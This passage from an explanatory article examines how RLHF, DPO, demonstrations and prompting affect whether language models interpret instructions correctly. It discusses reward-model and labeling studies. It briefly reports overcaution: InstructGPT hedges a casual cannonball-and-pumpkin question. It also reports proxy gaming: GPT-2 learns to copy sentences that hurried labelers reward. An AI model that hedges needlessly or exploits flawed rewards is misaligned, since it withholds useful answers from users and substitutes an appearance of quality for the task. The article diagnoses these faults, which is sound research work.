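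loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

Training on this loss makes the preferred response more likely, relative to the other one, than it was under the starting model. In the bee example, the optimum is the same as before: 98 percent of responses are articles when 90 percent of labelers prefer them and β is 0.5. DPO is simpler because the model doesn't have to generate responses during training, but it depends on the starting model in a similar way. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that the reward implied by DPO is undefined for a response the starting model gives zero probability, and unreliable where that probability is very small.

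### Why judging can be easier than specifying

Choosing between two finished responses is much easier than specifying good responses in advance. To write such a specification, a team would have to settle everything that the bee prompt leaves open, then do the same for every other kind of prompt, including kinds that nobody has thought of. If one response is an article and the other isn't, a labeler can prefer the article without being able to write a good one or state a general rule that explains the choice. Rafailov and colleagues observe that such relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

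However, each comparison carries little information, because it is a choice between two options and can only teach the model about ways the two responses differ. If both articles include an invented interview with a beekeeper, no ranking of the two will discourage invented interviews. The labeler also has to notice the differences that matter, and checking a long technical report for a subtle error can take nearly as much expertise as writing it.

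Whether judging is also easier for a model to learn is a separate question. Swamy and colleagues studied why training with a reward model usually works better than training directly on the same comparisons, as DPO does. This seems odd, because the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and generating more responses adds no new human judgments. They proved that the two methods give the same result if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

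Their experiments gave a different result. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts using two methods, with the same starting model, human comparisons and training algorithm for both. In the first, the model learned directly from the comparisons. In the second, the model generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and the model learned from the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second method won by 10 to 12 percentage points, whether the researchers used all of the comparisons or only a fraction.

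The best-supported of the explanations Swamy and colleagues tested was that a model that judges summaries well is simpler than one that writes them well. The judging model can be learned from limited data, and training can then search only among writing models that it rates highly. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries about as well as one as large as the language model.

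The researchers also tested cases where the advantage should disappear. When summaries were only two words long, so that writing one was hardly more complex than judging it, the reward model improved results by only about 1 point. In another test, they scored each summary by how many of its words appeared, in order, in a particular human-written summary of the post. A judge would need to know that human summary for every post, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The reward model gave no advantage in this test.

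These results are good evidence that judging can be easier to learn than writing, but they come from a summarization task, where the intended task was never ambiguous. They also don't directly compare reward training with imitating demonstrations, though Swamy and colleagues cite similar findings from work that starts with demonstrations. The last test is the most relevant to misreadings. If the person who typed the bee prompt had one particular article in mind, a labeler's judgment of other articles would help little. But recognizing that a response is an article is usually much easier than writing one, so a reward model should have an advantage in learning the right reading.

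The advantage isn't universal. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as the usual reinforcement learning method. In their summarization test, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for reinforcement learning. This is compatible with the finding of Swamy and colleagues, who used DPO's loss in both versions and changed only where the training pairs came from. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that either approach can do better. With unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well when the reward model can represent the true reward but the language model can't represent the best set of responses. DPO does at least as well when the language model can represent the best set of responses but the reward model can't represent the true reward, because the poor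 reward model would mislead RLHF.

To study learning from limited data, Shi and colleagues built a task where the reward depends on only k of a response's d features. DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, where n is the number of comparisons, while a suitable method for learning the reward can reduce the error to roughly k log(d)/n. If only 5 of 1,000 features matter, d is 1,000 but k log(d) is about 35. Whether a response is an article or advice about writing one probably depends on a few features, in which case a modest number of comparisons could teach a reward model to tell them apart.

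## What prompting, demonstrations and reward training each contribute

A modest number of comparisons may be enough to teach a reward model to distinguish an article about bees from advice on writing one. But a user could also type "Write an article about bees", and a company could put a standing instruction to that effect before every prompt. If one sentence can fix a misreading, whether it is worth paying labelers to fix it depends on what human feedback changes in a model. Researchers have explained this in two ways.

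### Teaching and eliciting

One explanation is that human feedback teaches a model to infer what the writer of a prompt wants. Labelers judge responses to thousands of different prompts, and no fixed way of responding would do well on all of them. The model therefore learns to use whatever evidence of intent a prompt contains, and keeps doing so on prompts unlike any in its training.

The other explanation is that human feedback elicits an ability the model already had. Pretraining text contains many requests followed by suitable replies, and predicting those replies well requires some understanding of what the requests meant. If this explanation is right, feedback does little more than make the model treat the prompt as a request by default.

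On the forum LessWrong, rpglover64 (2023) asked in *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model* how fine-tuning gives GPT-3 the new capability of following instructions. Jozdien replied that the capability wasn't new, because GPT-3 would already answer a question if the prompt put "Q:" before it and "A:" after it. In Jozdien's view, fine-tuning mostly removed the need for this wrapper and stopped the model from inventing further questions. rpglover64 accepted that GPT-3 had learned from question-and-answer pages how to answer questions, but doubted that removing the need for the wrapper was such a small change.

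If feedback brings out an ability the base model already has, a good prompt should make that model interpret underspecified instructions almost as well as a trained one, and a little training of almost any relevant kind should make up the difference. If feedback instead teaches the ability, how well the model interprets instructions should depend on whether its training data contains cases where it has to work out what someone meant.

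Neither explanation is specific to one training method. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good demonstrations can give a model behavior it would never have produced otherwise, while reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point may only amplify what it already does. The bee calculation was an example of amplification because training multiplied the odds the starting model already gave to articles.

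### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues compared four versions of the 175-billion-parameter model: GPT-3 alone, GPT-3 with a fixed text before every prompt to get it to follow instructions, GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning, and InstructGPT. To find the fixed text, two of the researchers each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and submitted their two best attempts. The team chose the one that gave GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model, so even the "prompting only" version relied partly on human comparisons.

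Labelers preferred each version to the one before it. In direct comparisons, they chose InstructGPT over plain GPT-3 85 percent of the time and over prompted GPT-3 71 percent of the time. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3, with or without the prompt. The small model almost certainly knew less and wrote less well, so it probably won largely by attempting the right task more often. The labelers' other ratings, pooled across model sizes, support this. Models trained with human feedback were less likely than GPT-3 to miss the instruction entirely and more likely to keep to explicit limits such as "2 paragraphs or less".

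The labelers' preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 held up when the researchers checked two possible sources of bias. Customers had written the test prompts for early InstructGPT models, which could put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The labelers had also produced the training data, but others who had produced none of it preferred InstructGPT about as often.

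Supervised fine-tuning on instructions didn't always help this much. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of standard language-processing tasks with instructions attached. The resulting models were only about as good as GPT-3 with the fixed text. They were worse than the model trained on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, despite being trained on more than 70 times as many examples. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that this is because such collections favor tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18 percent of what customers asked for, compared with about 57 percent for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

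These win rates rank the models but don't measure how much better one is than another. InstructGPT beat the supervised model 73 percent of the time, and the supervised model beat the FLAN model about 70 percent of the time. If each model had a single quality score, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the odds would multiply and InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model about 87 percent of the time, rather than the 78 percent observed.

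The demonstrations seem to have taught the model something broader than their exact wording. After one pass through them, the model got worse at predicting demonstrations it hadn't seen, which is usually a reason to stop training. The researchers trained it for 16 passes because the extra training improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings.

Reinforcement learning improved the responses further but lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing in ordinary pretraining text during this training recovered most of the loss. Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well, because it greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the scores on two reading tests.

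InstructGPT's French story about the frog and its answers to questions about code suggest that it had learned to follow instructions in general, since both French and code were rare in its fine-tuning data. However, Ouyang and colleagues only looked at examples and didn't measure how often it succeeded. GPT-3 could also do these tasks with more careful prompting, so the skills probably came from pretraining. Fine-tuning probably taught InstructGPT to use them when asked, and this tendency carried over to French and code.

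### Sentences with two possible tasks

A labeler who prefers one response to another may be rewarding better writing as well as a better reading of the prompt. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, tried to isolate the reading with a benchmark called AmbiBench. The model has to label sentences X or Y according to one feature, but every sentence has two features that could determine the label. "The duck is in the canyon", for instance, mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. The six features come in three pairs:

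- whether the subject is a human or an animal, and whether the location is indoors or outdoors
- whether the sentence mentions a religious leader, and whether the pronoun is "he" or "she"
- whether the sentence has a proper noun, and whether it has a negation

Each pair gives two tasks, one for each feature. Spotting an animal in a short sentence is easy, so most of the difficulty is working out which task to do.

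In the first experiment, the prompt contained two labeled sentences whose labels were consistent with either of two features, and a third sentence for which the features implied different labels. Some prompts named the feature that mattered, and others replaced its name with "[category withheld]". Without the name, people and many of the models scored about 50 percent, which is what guessing would give. People still scored 100 percent when the feature was negation, perhaps because a "not" stands out to human readers.

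When the prompt named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks, although only 33 people took part and each labeled one sentence. Two OpenAI models trained on human feedback data, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. All the other models did fairly poorly, including two base models with over 170 billion parameters but no human feedback training, and smaller OpenAI models trained with human feedback. Tamkin and colleagues concluded that models needed both scale and human feedback to do well.

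The second experiment always withheld the feature and showed up to 20 sentences, each followed by its correct label. In principle, a model needs very few of them. The researchers chose each sentence's two features independently and at random, so each sentence after the first has a one-in-two chance of ruling out one of the tasks. After five sentences, only one prompt in 16 should still be ambiguous. The researchers compared the models with an ideal learner that guesses until the examples rule out one task and is always right afterwards.

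No model matched the ideal learner, but text-davinci-002 did best and clearly outperformed the 96 human participants. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling this superhuman, since people may have become tired or distracted over 20 sentences. Human feedback data greatly improved the largest OpenAI model but made a smaller one, curie, worse.

The large models may have succeeded because some of the instructions that OpenAI's labelers had written to go with sets of examples were ambiguous. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the base model davinci on 272 ambiguous prompts covering four of the features, and tested it on the other two. The fine-tuned model matched text-davinci-002 and seemed to do better over the first eight sentences. As a control, they fine-tuned davinci on the same kind of prompts but varied only one feature in each, so that there was nothing to disambiguate, and found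 no improvement.

The control is the best evidence that the training taught the model something. Practice at choosing between readings helped, even on features the model hadn't practiced on, while practice with the format didn't. But 272 examples seem far too few to build the ability to weigh evidence about a task from nothing. Davinci probably already had some of this ability and learned to use it.

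A model that labels sentences correctly may still be unable to tell a user how it has interpreted the task. After 20 examples, the researchers asked two of the best models what the withheld category was. The models sometimes named religious leaders or proper nouns correctly but struggled with the other features.

AmbiBench is very artificial, and real prompts can have many more than two readings. In a more realistic test, Tamkin and colleagues showed text-davinci-002 two commands that each created cloud storage in a Japanese data center for someone with a Japanese name. They then asked for storage for someone with a non-Japanese name. The model changed the location only some of the time, and far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one more example, with a name of the same origin as the new person's, almost eliminated the problem.

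### Which models used reinforcement learning

The model that did best in AmbiBench's second experiment, text-davinci-002, wasn't directly trained with RLHF, so its result isn't direct evidence for that method. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post whose comments summarize OpenAI's model index, explains that text-davinci-002 used FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and on model responses that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Only text-davinci-003 used reinforcement learning against a reward model, as in the InstructGPT paper. Human judgments shaped both models, but for text-davinci-002 they only determined which examples it imitated.

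The distinction isn't exact. Jan Leike of OpenAI said the top-rated responses came from a mix of earlier models, with few if any from base models. If some of those earlier models had been trained with reinforcement learning, text-davinci-002 could have picked up some effects of that training by imitating their responses.

Also, davinci was the original GPT-3, while text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 belonged to OpenAI's newer GPT-3.5 series. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have differed in size and pretraining data, so comparing them can't establish that human feedback made the difference. The experiment with 272 examples is more reliable because it compares davinci before and after fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning was only supervised.

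### Hearing "no" in "I wore gloves"

Another test of reading intent uses implicatures from everyday conversation, which are meanings a speaker conveys without stating them. If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and hears "I wore gloves", the answer is no. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested models on 600 such exchanges. For most models, it measured whether the correct ending, "which means yes" or "which means no", was more probable after the exchange than the incorrect one. The tests used six wordings, and some included solved examples in the prompt.

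| | Training | Accuracy with no examples | With five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175B) | Base model | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| text-davinci-001 | Supervised | 72.3% | 74.5% |
| text-davinci-002 | Supervised | 70.6% | 79.6% |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF | 71.2% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4 | Unpublished | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| People | | 86.2% | |

The three text-davinci models did much better than GPT-3, but text-davinci-003, the one trained with reinforcement learning, did not clearly beat the two supervised models. With no examples, it was within two points of both. With five examples, it was level with text-davinci-002, though it scored higher, 83.6 percent to 80.1, when the prompt showed how to reason step by step. The comparison is again imperfect because the models were pretrained differently, but there is little sign that understanding implicature depended on a reward model.

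The kind of supervised data seemed to matter. T0 and Flan-T5, which were trained with one instruction per dataset, scored 55.6 and 60.8 percent with no examples in the prompt, hardly better than base models. Ruis and colleagues suggest that the successful models benefited from a new instruction with every training example, which exposes a model to many more tasks. This fits the poor results of FLAN and T0 compared with InstructGPT's demonstrations.

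The researchers compared a base model from Cohere with an instruction-tuned version of it. The tuned version scored 60.2 percent with no examples and 72.8 percent with one. A single example is unlikely to teach a model implicature, so the researchers suspected that it mostly showed the model what sort of answer to give. To check, they gave the examples random labels, and accuracy didn't fall, as one would expect if the model already had the ability and the prompt elicited it.

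Ruis and colleagues reasonably concluded that pretraining alone hadn't yet produced this kind of understanding, but that conclusion is now out of date. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with newer base models and no examples. OLMo-2 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters scored between 70.5 and 75.5 percent, about as well as the fine-tuned text-davinci models and far better than GPT-3. Even a Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 63.8 percent. Some of this improvement may come from newer pretraining data that contains more questions and answers, which would mean these base models aren't quite comparable to those of 2020.

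Later training still helped in a harder test by the same researchers. They gave models a question, such as "Are you going to the gym?", and two suitable replies, such as "Yes, I've been slacking off lately" and "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The models had to explain what each speaker intended and why someone might choose that wording, and GPT-4.1 judged the explanations. The supervised version beat the base model more often than not for five of the six models compared, but the base version of the largest OLMo-2 won 57 percent of the time. Versions trained further on preference comparisons, using DPO, beat the supervised versions for all six models, with win rates from 55 to 92 percent.

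These gains may overstate the improvement in understanding. The task rewards clarity as well as correctness, and training on comparisons is an effective way to make text clearer. The reference explanations also came from GPT-4o, and DPO probably brought the models closer to its style. Human judges agreed fairly well with GPT-4.1, but they can also prefer clear prose. The yes-or-no test avoids this problem, and the newer base models did well on it without fine-tuning.

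### How little it takes to adapt a model

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that pretraining supplies almost all of a model's abilities, and that later training mainly teaches it which style of response to use with people. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in LIMA (2023), where they turned a base model into a strong instruction follower with only 1,000 examples. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin and colleagues used a carefully designed prompt to get a base model to follow instructions without further training.

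*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) cites both papers, along with *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt and colleagues), as support for the hypothesis, but objects that nobody had defined it precisely enough to test. Critics pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps rising with a lot more fine-tuning, which seems to contradict the hypothesis unless it specifies what level of performance counts.

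Their solution is to measure how much information one must add to a model to reach a given level:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model's weights θ

The program can contain training examples, changes to the weights or a prompt, so the measure puts all three on the same scale. The hypothesis is then that, for many tasks, the shortest working program is short with a pretrained model and long without one. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short ones that work, which give an upper limit on the minimum length.

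They found programs as small as 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, that gave strong performance on some of their tasks. Pretraining first made strong performance possible, but getting the best performance from the pretrained model typically took programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training (all the training that follows pretraining), much shorter programs reached the same performance. Most of the ability therefore seems to come from pretraining, with post-training eliciting it. But an ability that takes a gigabyte to reach is of little use to someone typing four words into a box, so post-training contributes substantially by making it easy to reach.

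Each time an InstructGPT labeler ranked nine responses, the ranking conveyed at most log₂(9!), or about 18.5 bits. Even if all 33,207 rankings had covered nine responses, they would have conveyed at most about 77 kilobytes in total. The reward model also learned from the prompts and responses themselves, but the responses came from models that could already write them. It's hard to see how so little information could have taught GPT-3 to write, but it could easily have specified which kinds of writing people wanted.

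Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately count only the length of the finished program, not the effort of finding it. A prompt of a few hundred words therefore counts as tiny even if it took weeks to find or, like the fixed text for GPT-3, needed a reward model to choose between candidates. This measure suits a question about what models contain, but not one about which method takes the least effort.

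### Written rules in place of training

If comparisons mostly convey what people want, it may be possible to write that in the prompt. *Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) automates this. The system shows a language model 20 comparisons and asks it for rules that would explain the choices. It then merges similar rules, checks them on other comparisons, and ranks them by how often they apply and how accurately they predict the choice. Another model turns the best rules into a prompt of 150 to 300 words.

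The researchers compared these written rules with DPO on 1,000 comparisons, using the same model, Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct. Another model, GLM-5.1, judged the responses to 100 new instructions in most of the datasets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each version won:

| Dataset | Rules against the original model | DPO against the original model | Rules against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
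| Technical questions | 66 | 71 | 83 |
| Code with planted bugs | 71 | 67 | 82 |
| Factual humility | 64 | 61 | 80 |
| Mathematics | 78 | 79 | 75 |
| Secure code | 73 | 68 | 73 |
| Therapy responses | 84 | 81 | 71 |
| General helpfulness | 55 | 70 | 58 |

The rules beat DPO on all seven datasets with a fiftieth of the comparisons, but several problems weaken this result. The researchers tried three models for writing the rules and reported the best one for each dataset, although the choice made little difference on average. They tested only one DPO recipe. On the therapy dataset, the judge gave no usable verdict for about 70 percent of pairs. Some results are also hard to reconcile. On mathematics, the rules and DPO did equally well against the original model, yet the rules beat DPO three times out of four when compared directly.

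On general helpfulness, the dataset most like the prompts people send to a chat assistant, the evidence favors DPO. DPO clearly improved on the original model, while the rules barely did. The rules beat DPO 58 percent of the time, but that is within the range of chance and depended on the judge. When Gemma 4 31B judged an earlier experiment with the same number of comparisons and the same model writing the rules, the rules won only 29 percent of the time. Krishnan and colleagues accept that a short set of rules can't cover such varied requests. DPO has an advantage here because what it learns doesn't have to be expressed in words.

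Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct could apply a page of rules to a new request because it had already learned to follow instructions, so the study also doesn't show that written rules can replace post-training. A base model might continue the page instead of applying the rules. Prompting has become a good substitute for further training largely because of the training companies do beforehand.

### Choosing the cheapest stage that works

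A team whose model misreads the bee prompt can begin by spelling out the request. If the model then writes good articles, as model A did in the earlier example, it only needs to be told which reading to prefer. For a writing tool where nearly everyone wants a finished document, one sentence in the standing prompt would probably be enough. Such a prompt is easy to inspect and change, but the model processes it again with every request, so a long one becomes expensive in a busy service.

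If the model still writes poor articles when the request is clear, as model B did, a better-worded prompt is unlikely to help much. Demonstrations can show it what a good article looks like. They are also the natural choice when the model almost never produces the right kind of response, because comparisons can only reward responses the model produces. The AmbiBench control suggests that the demonstrations should include prompts with more than one plausible reading. If every example began with "Write an article about", the model would learn to write articles but not to recognize less explicit requests for them.

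Comparisons and reward training are most useful for a general assistant, whose users ask for too many different things for anyone to write a rule or a demonstration for each. They also help when people can tell which of two responses is better but can't easily write the better one. There is good evidence that they improve responses beyond what demonstrations achieve, both for InstructGPT and for the newer models that Yu and colleagues tested. The evidence that reinforcement learning in particular helps a model understand what people mean is much weaker. Reinforcement learning added almost nothing on implicature, and the gains in the study by Yu and colleagues came from DPO.

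Customers who use a company's model through its interface may not have all these options. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users. Someone building a new product on OpenAI's models would therefore have to correct a misreading with a prompt or switch to a model whose weights they can train.

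## How a faulty reward signal produces misread answers

A team that trains its own model can use comparisons to correct a misreading, but comparisons can also cause one. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more common, whether or not they do what the person wanted. If a reward model gives the advice on writing a higher score than the bee article, a model that sometimes wrote the article before training will hardly ever write it afterward.

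### Ruling out other causes

Some apparent misreadings have nothing to do with the reward. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT did worse when an instruction had several constraints, such as a request for ten movies made in the 1930s and set in France. A model that lists movies from the wrong decade may seem to have misread the request when it just doesn't know enough movies that fit, and better rankings would do little to fix that.

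A team can test whether the model is able to do the task by spelling out the request. If the responses become good, the team can then have the reward model score several pairs of responses to the original prompt, with one response in each pair doing the intended task and the other misreading it. The two should be about equally long and well written, or the scores may reflect differences in length or writing quality instead.

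If the reward model usually scores responses that misread the instruction higher than those that read it correctly, the reward model is at fault. If it scores the correct responses higher but the trained model still rarely produces them, the starting model may have produced too few of them for training to reinforce, or the KL penalty may have been too strong.

### A reward that barely depends on the prompt

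The standard loss only requires a reward model to score the preferred response above the other. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can often do this without using the prompt. There are so many possible responses that most pairs in a dataset occur with only one prompt. The reward model can therefore reach a low loss by learning which responses are better in general, for instance because they are clearer or longer. Such a model might prefer the bee article to the advice because the article is better prose, and would still prefer it if the person had asked how to write an article.

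To test for this, Mao and colleagues measured the gap between the scores an existing reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, gave to the preferred and rejected responses in two of its training datasets. They then replaced each prompt with others drawn at random from the same data. The gaps stayed centered near their original values.

A similar test seems to give the opposite result. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, scored each response under its own prompt and four random ones. For seven reward models, the response's own prompt gave the highest score 88 to 99 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. A random prompt lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations.

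Both results can be true of the same model, as these invented scores show:

| Prompt | Article's score | Advice's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An article about bees | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| A question about income tax | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| How do I write an article about bees? | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Both scores drop by 4 points under the tax question, so the reward model clearly penalizes both responses for not fitting it. But the gap between the scores doesn't change, and only the gap affects which response reinforcement learning favors for a given prompt. That makes the test by Mao and colleagues more relevant to misreadings. Its weakness is that it uses random prompts. No particular gap is correct for two bee texts that answer a tax question, so an unchanged gap isn't necessarily an error. The last row shows a definite error, because the advice should score higher.

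A better test would therefore use a closely related prompt that ought to reverse the order of two responses' scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski partly did this by having a language model write prompts for related but different tasks. For six of the seven reward models, these prompts lowered the score only about half to three quarters as much as random prompts did. However, the researchers measured how far each response's score fell, not whether the preference between two responses reversed.

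They also found that a formatting mistake can produce a similar symptom. Leaving out the end-of-text marker shrank the penalty for a random prompt by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five main models that use one. A team should check for this mistake before retraining a model.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss when a reward model gives too little weight to the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model that all ranked about 75 percent of held-out response pairs correctly. When the original prompt was replaced with a random one, scores fell by about 2.8 standard deviations in the version trained on numerical ratings, but by only about 2.0 in versions trained only on which response was preferred.

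Mao and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the order of training. They split each gap into a part that depends on the prompt and a part, Δr₂, that depends only on the two responses. They choose Δr₂ so that, once it is subtracted, the reward model has no average preference between the responses:

average over prompts of σ(Δr(x, y₁, y₂) − Δr₂(y₁, y₂)) = 1/2

The average gives more weight to prompts that were more likely to produce those responses. At each step, training uses the pairs with a small Δr₂ and puts many of the others back for later. The model already gets pairs with a large Δr₂ right from the responses alone, so more training on them would mostly strengthen its reliance on the responses alone.

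With this method, an 8-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy rose from 72 to 82 percent on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. RewardBench doesn't directly measure how much the scores depend on the prompt, so the gain is only indirect evidence that the method fixed this fault.

A more obvious remedy is to add comparisons in which a different prompt reverses the preference between the same two responses. Mao and colleagues tried a version of this as a stress test. They copied half of a dataset's comparisons, added a request for the longest or shortest possible response to each copied prompt, and reversed the preference to match. With ordinary training, a 1-billion-parameter model came to favor the responses that people had originally rejected, and its RewardBench accuracy fell from 52.0 to 46.4 percent. Length was easier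 to learn than whatever had decided the original preferences. With the new method, accuracy was 51.6 percent. Reversed pairs may still help, but they should differ in what the person wants, as the article and the advice do, rather than in something as easy to detect as length.

### Recovering the prompt from the response

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) add a direct measure of how well a response reflects its prompt. Their method, CARP, assumes that one should be able to infer a prompt from a response that addresses it.

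The researchers collected four responses to each of 20,000 prompts, ran each response through Llama-3-8B, and reduced the network's internal activity to a small set of active features. They then trained a linear decoder to predict Llama's internal representation of the prompt from those features. Four responses to one prompt differ in style but share a purpose, so the decoder should learn to rely on what they share. In a check on 300 responses, the decoder ranked the original above a padded or flattering rewrite 87.7 percent of the time. A decoder trained on 80,000 prompts with one response each did so 83.3 percent of the time.

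The decoder's squared error, s(x, y), is low when the response makes the prompt easy to recover. CARP adds it to the reward model's loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) + k(s(x, y_w) − s(x, y_l)))

where k sets how much the error counts. If a share p of labelers prefer the article to the advice, this loss is lowest when the article's score exceeds the advice's by

log(p / (1 − p)) + k(s(x, advice) − s(x, article))

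The first term is the labelers' preference, as before. The second is a bonus for whichever response makes the prompt easier to recover.

To test the result, Lu and colleagues had a model write two long versions of each good response, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted mildly off it. An ordinary reward model with 9 billion parameters preferred the on-topic version 50.0 percent of the time, no better than chance. The CARP reward model of the same size preferred it 64.2 percent of the time. With 2 billion parameters, the figures were 39.8 and 56.4 percent.

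The improvement at both sizes is encouraging, but the test provides little evidence about serious misreadings. In one example, the drifting version answers a question about why the Kardashians are so famous, then adds remarks about how social media blurs public and private life. The number of pairs is also unclear. The researchers describe 100 for helpfulness, the only area they report, but 64.2 percent of 100 is not a whole number. With about 100 pairs, chance could move each figure by nearly 10 points in either direction.

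CARP might not help with the bee prompt at all. Advice on writing an article about bees mentions both articles and bees, so the decoder could recover the prompt from the advice at least as easily as from the article. The decoder also distinguished preferred responses from rejected ones only 48.7 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. Lu and colleagues reasonably take this to mean that the decoder adds information the labels lack, but it also means that CARP can't make up for bad labels.

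The method is particularly weak on safety prompts because the right response to a harmful request is often a refusal, which may reveal little about the request, whereas a dangerous answer reveals it fully. Lu and colleagues therefore switched off the extra term when the preferred response had a much higher error than the other, which affected about 7 percent of the 9B model's training pairs. Accuracy on safety prompts still fell from 89.7 to 88.2 percent for the 9B model and from 83.2 to 79.1 percent for the 2B model. When they set the threshold so high that the term should almost always have stayed on, the 2B model's accuracy fell to 65.7 percent.

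CARP raised the 9B model's overall RewardBench accuracy from 83.2 to 86.8 percent, but it had a much smaller effect on final responses. When the reward model picked the best of eight responses, its picks beat GPT-4's responses 41.0 percent of the time with or without CARP. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 48.3 to 49.9 percent with CARP.

### Labelers who judge by polish

A reward model that makes full use of the prompt will still learn the wrong reading if labelers reward it. Take the bee prompt again, with articles making up 37.5 percent of responses before training. Suppose the labelers are in a hurry and judge responses by how finished they look. The how-to guide has headings and a neat list of steps, and 60 percent of labelers prefer it to the article. Training then multiplies the odds of an article by

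(0.4 / 0.6)^(1/β)

With β at 0.5, this factor is 0.44, and articles fall to 21 percent of responses. With β at 0.25, the factor is 0.20, and articles fall to 11 percent. Optimizing harder makes the error worse because the model follows the mistaken labels more closely.

The kind of carelessness matters as much as the amount. Suppose that 90 percent of careful labelers prefer the article, but that half of all labelers are careless:

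| What the careless half do | Labelers who prefer the article | Articles after training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 70% | 77% |
| Always choose the polished guide | 45% | 29% |

If all the labelers were careful, articles would rise to 98 percent. Random choices, however common, can only weaken the correction, but a habit shared among labelers can reverse it.

OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019, when Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used 60,000 human comparisons to train GPT-2 to summarize text (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). The model learned to copy whole sentences from the original while skipping irrelevant opening material. Labelers rated these summaries very highly, and the researchers suspected that the labelers were relying on simple rules of thumb. Copied sentences are easy to check and usually accurate, but someone who asks for a summary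 generally wants the whole text condensed, not a few sentences lifted from it.

Comparing the reward model with the labels won't expose this fault, because the reward model may predict the labels accurately. The team needs to have the labels reviewed by people with more time and clear instructions to decide what the prompt asked for before they consider style. If the labeling form has a box for responses that did the wrong task, as InstructGPT's did, an easier check is to look for responses that ranked above others even though their box was ticked and the others' wasn't. If there are many, the team could have labelers rank only the responses that attempt the right task.

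Extra labelers reduce random errors but not shared ones. Each response in HelpSteer2, a public dataset, has three to five ratings, and its score is the average of the three that agree most. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate the reliability of a single labeler in that dataset at between 0.48 and 0.78, depending on the method, where 1 would mean no random error. Averaging the ratings of three labelers, each with reliability r, gives a reliability of 3r / (1 + 2r), so 0.48 becomes 0.73. But keeping only the ratings that agree could discard the rating of the one labeler who noticed that a response did the wrong task.

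### A sensible rule that spreads too far

Labelers can also follow their instructions carefully and still teach a model the wrong lesson. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3 answered that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. The researchers thought the pumpkin would most likely explode, but InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately, listed factors such as the cannonball's density, and offered possibilities from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. In effect, it treated a casual question as a request for an exact prediction.

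"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" suggests that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because of the instructions given to labelers. Labelers were told to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty, so they may have tended to favor responses that hedged. The reward model would then have learned to score hedging highly even when the answer was fairly clear.

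Dropping the rule would have had a downside, because the caution that spoils the pumpkin answer is useful when a model doesn't know the answer. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common false beliefs, the researchers told models to reply "I have no comment" when unsure. InstructGPT tended to give true but uninformative answers rather than confident falsehoods, while GPT-3 did this less reliably.

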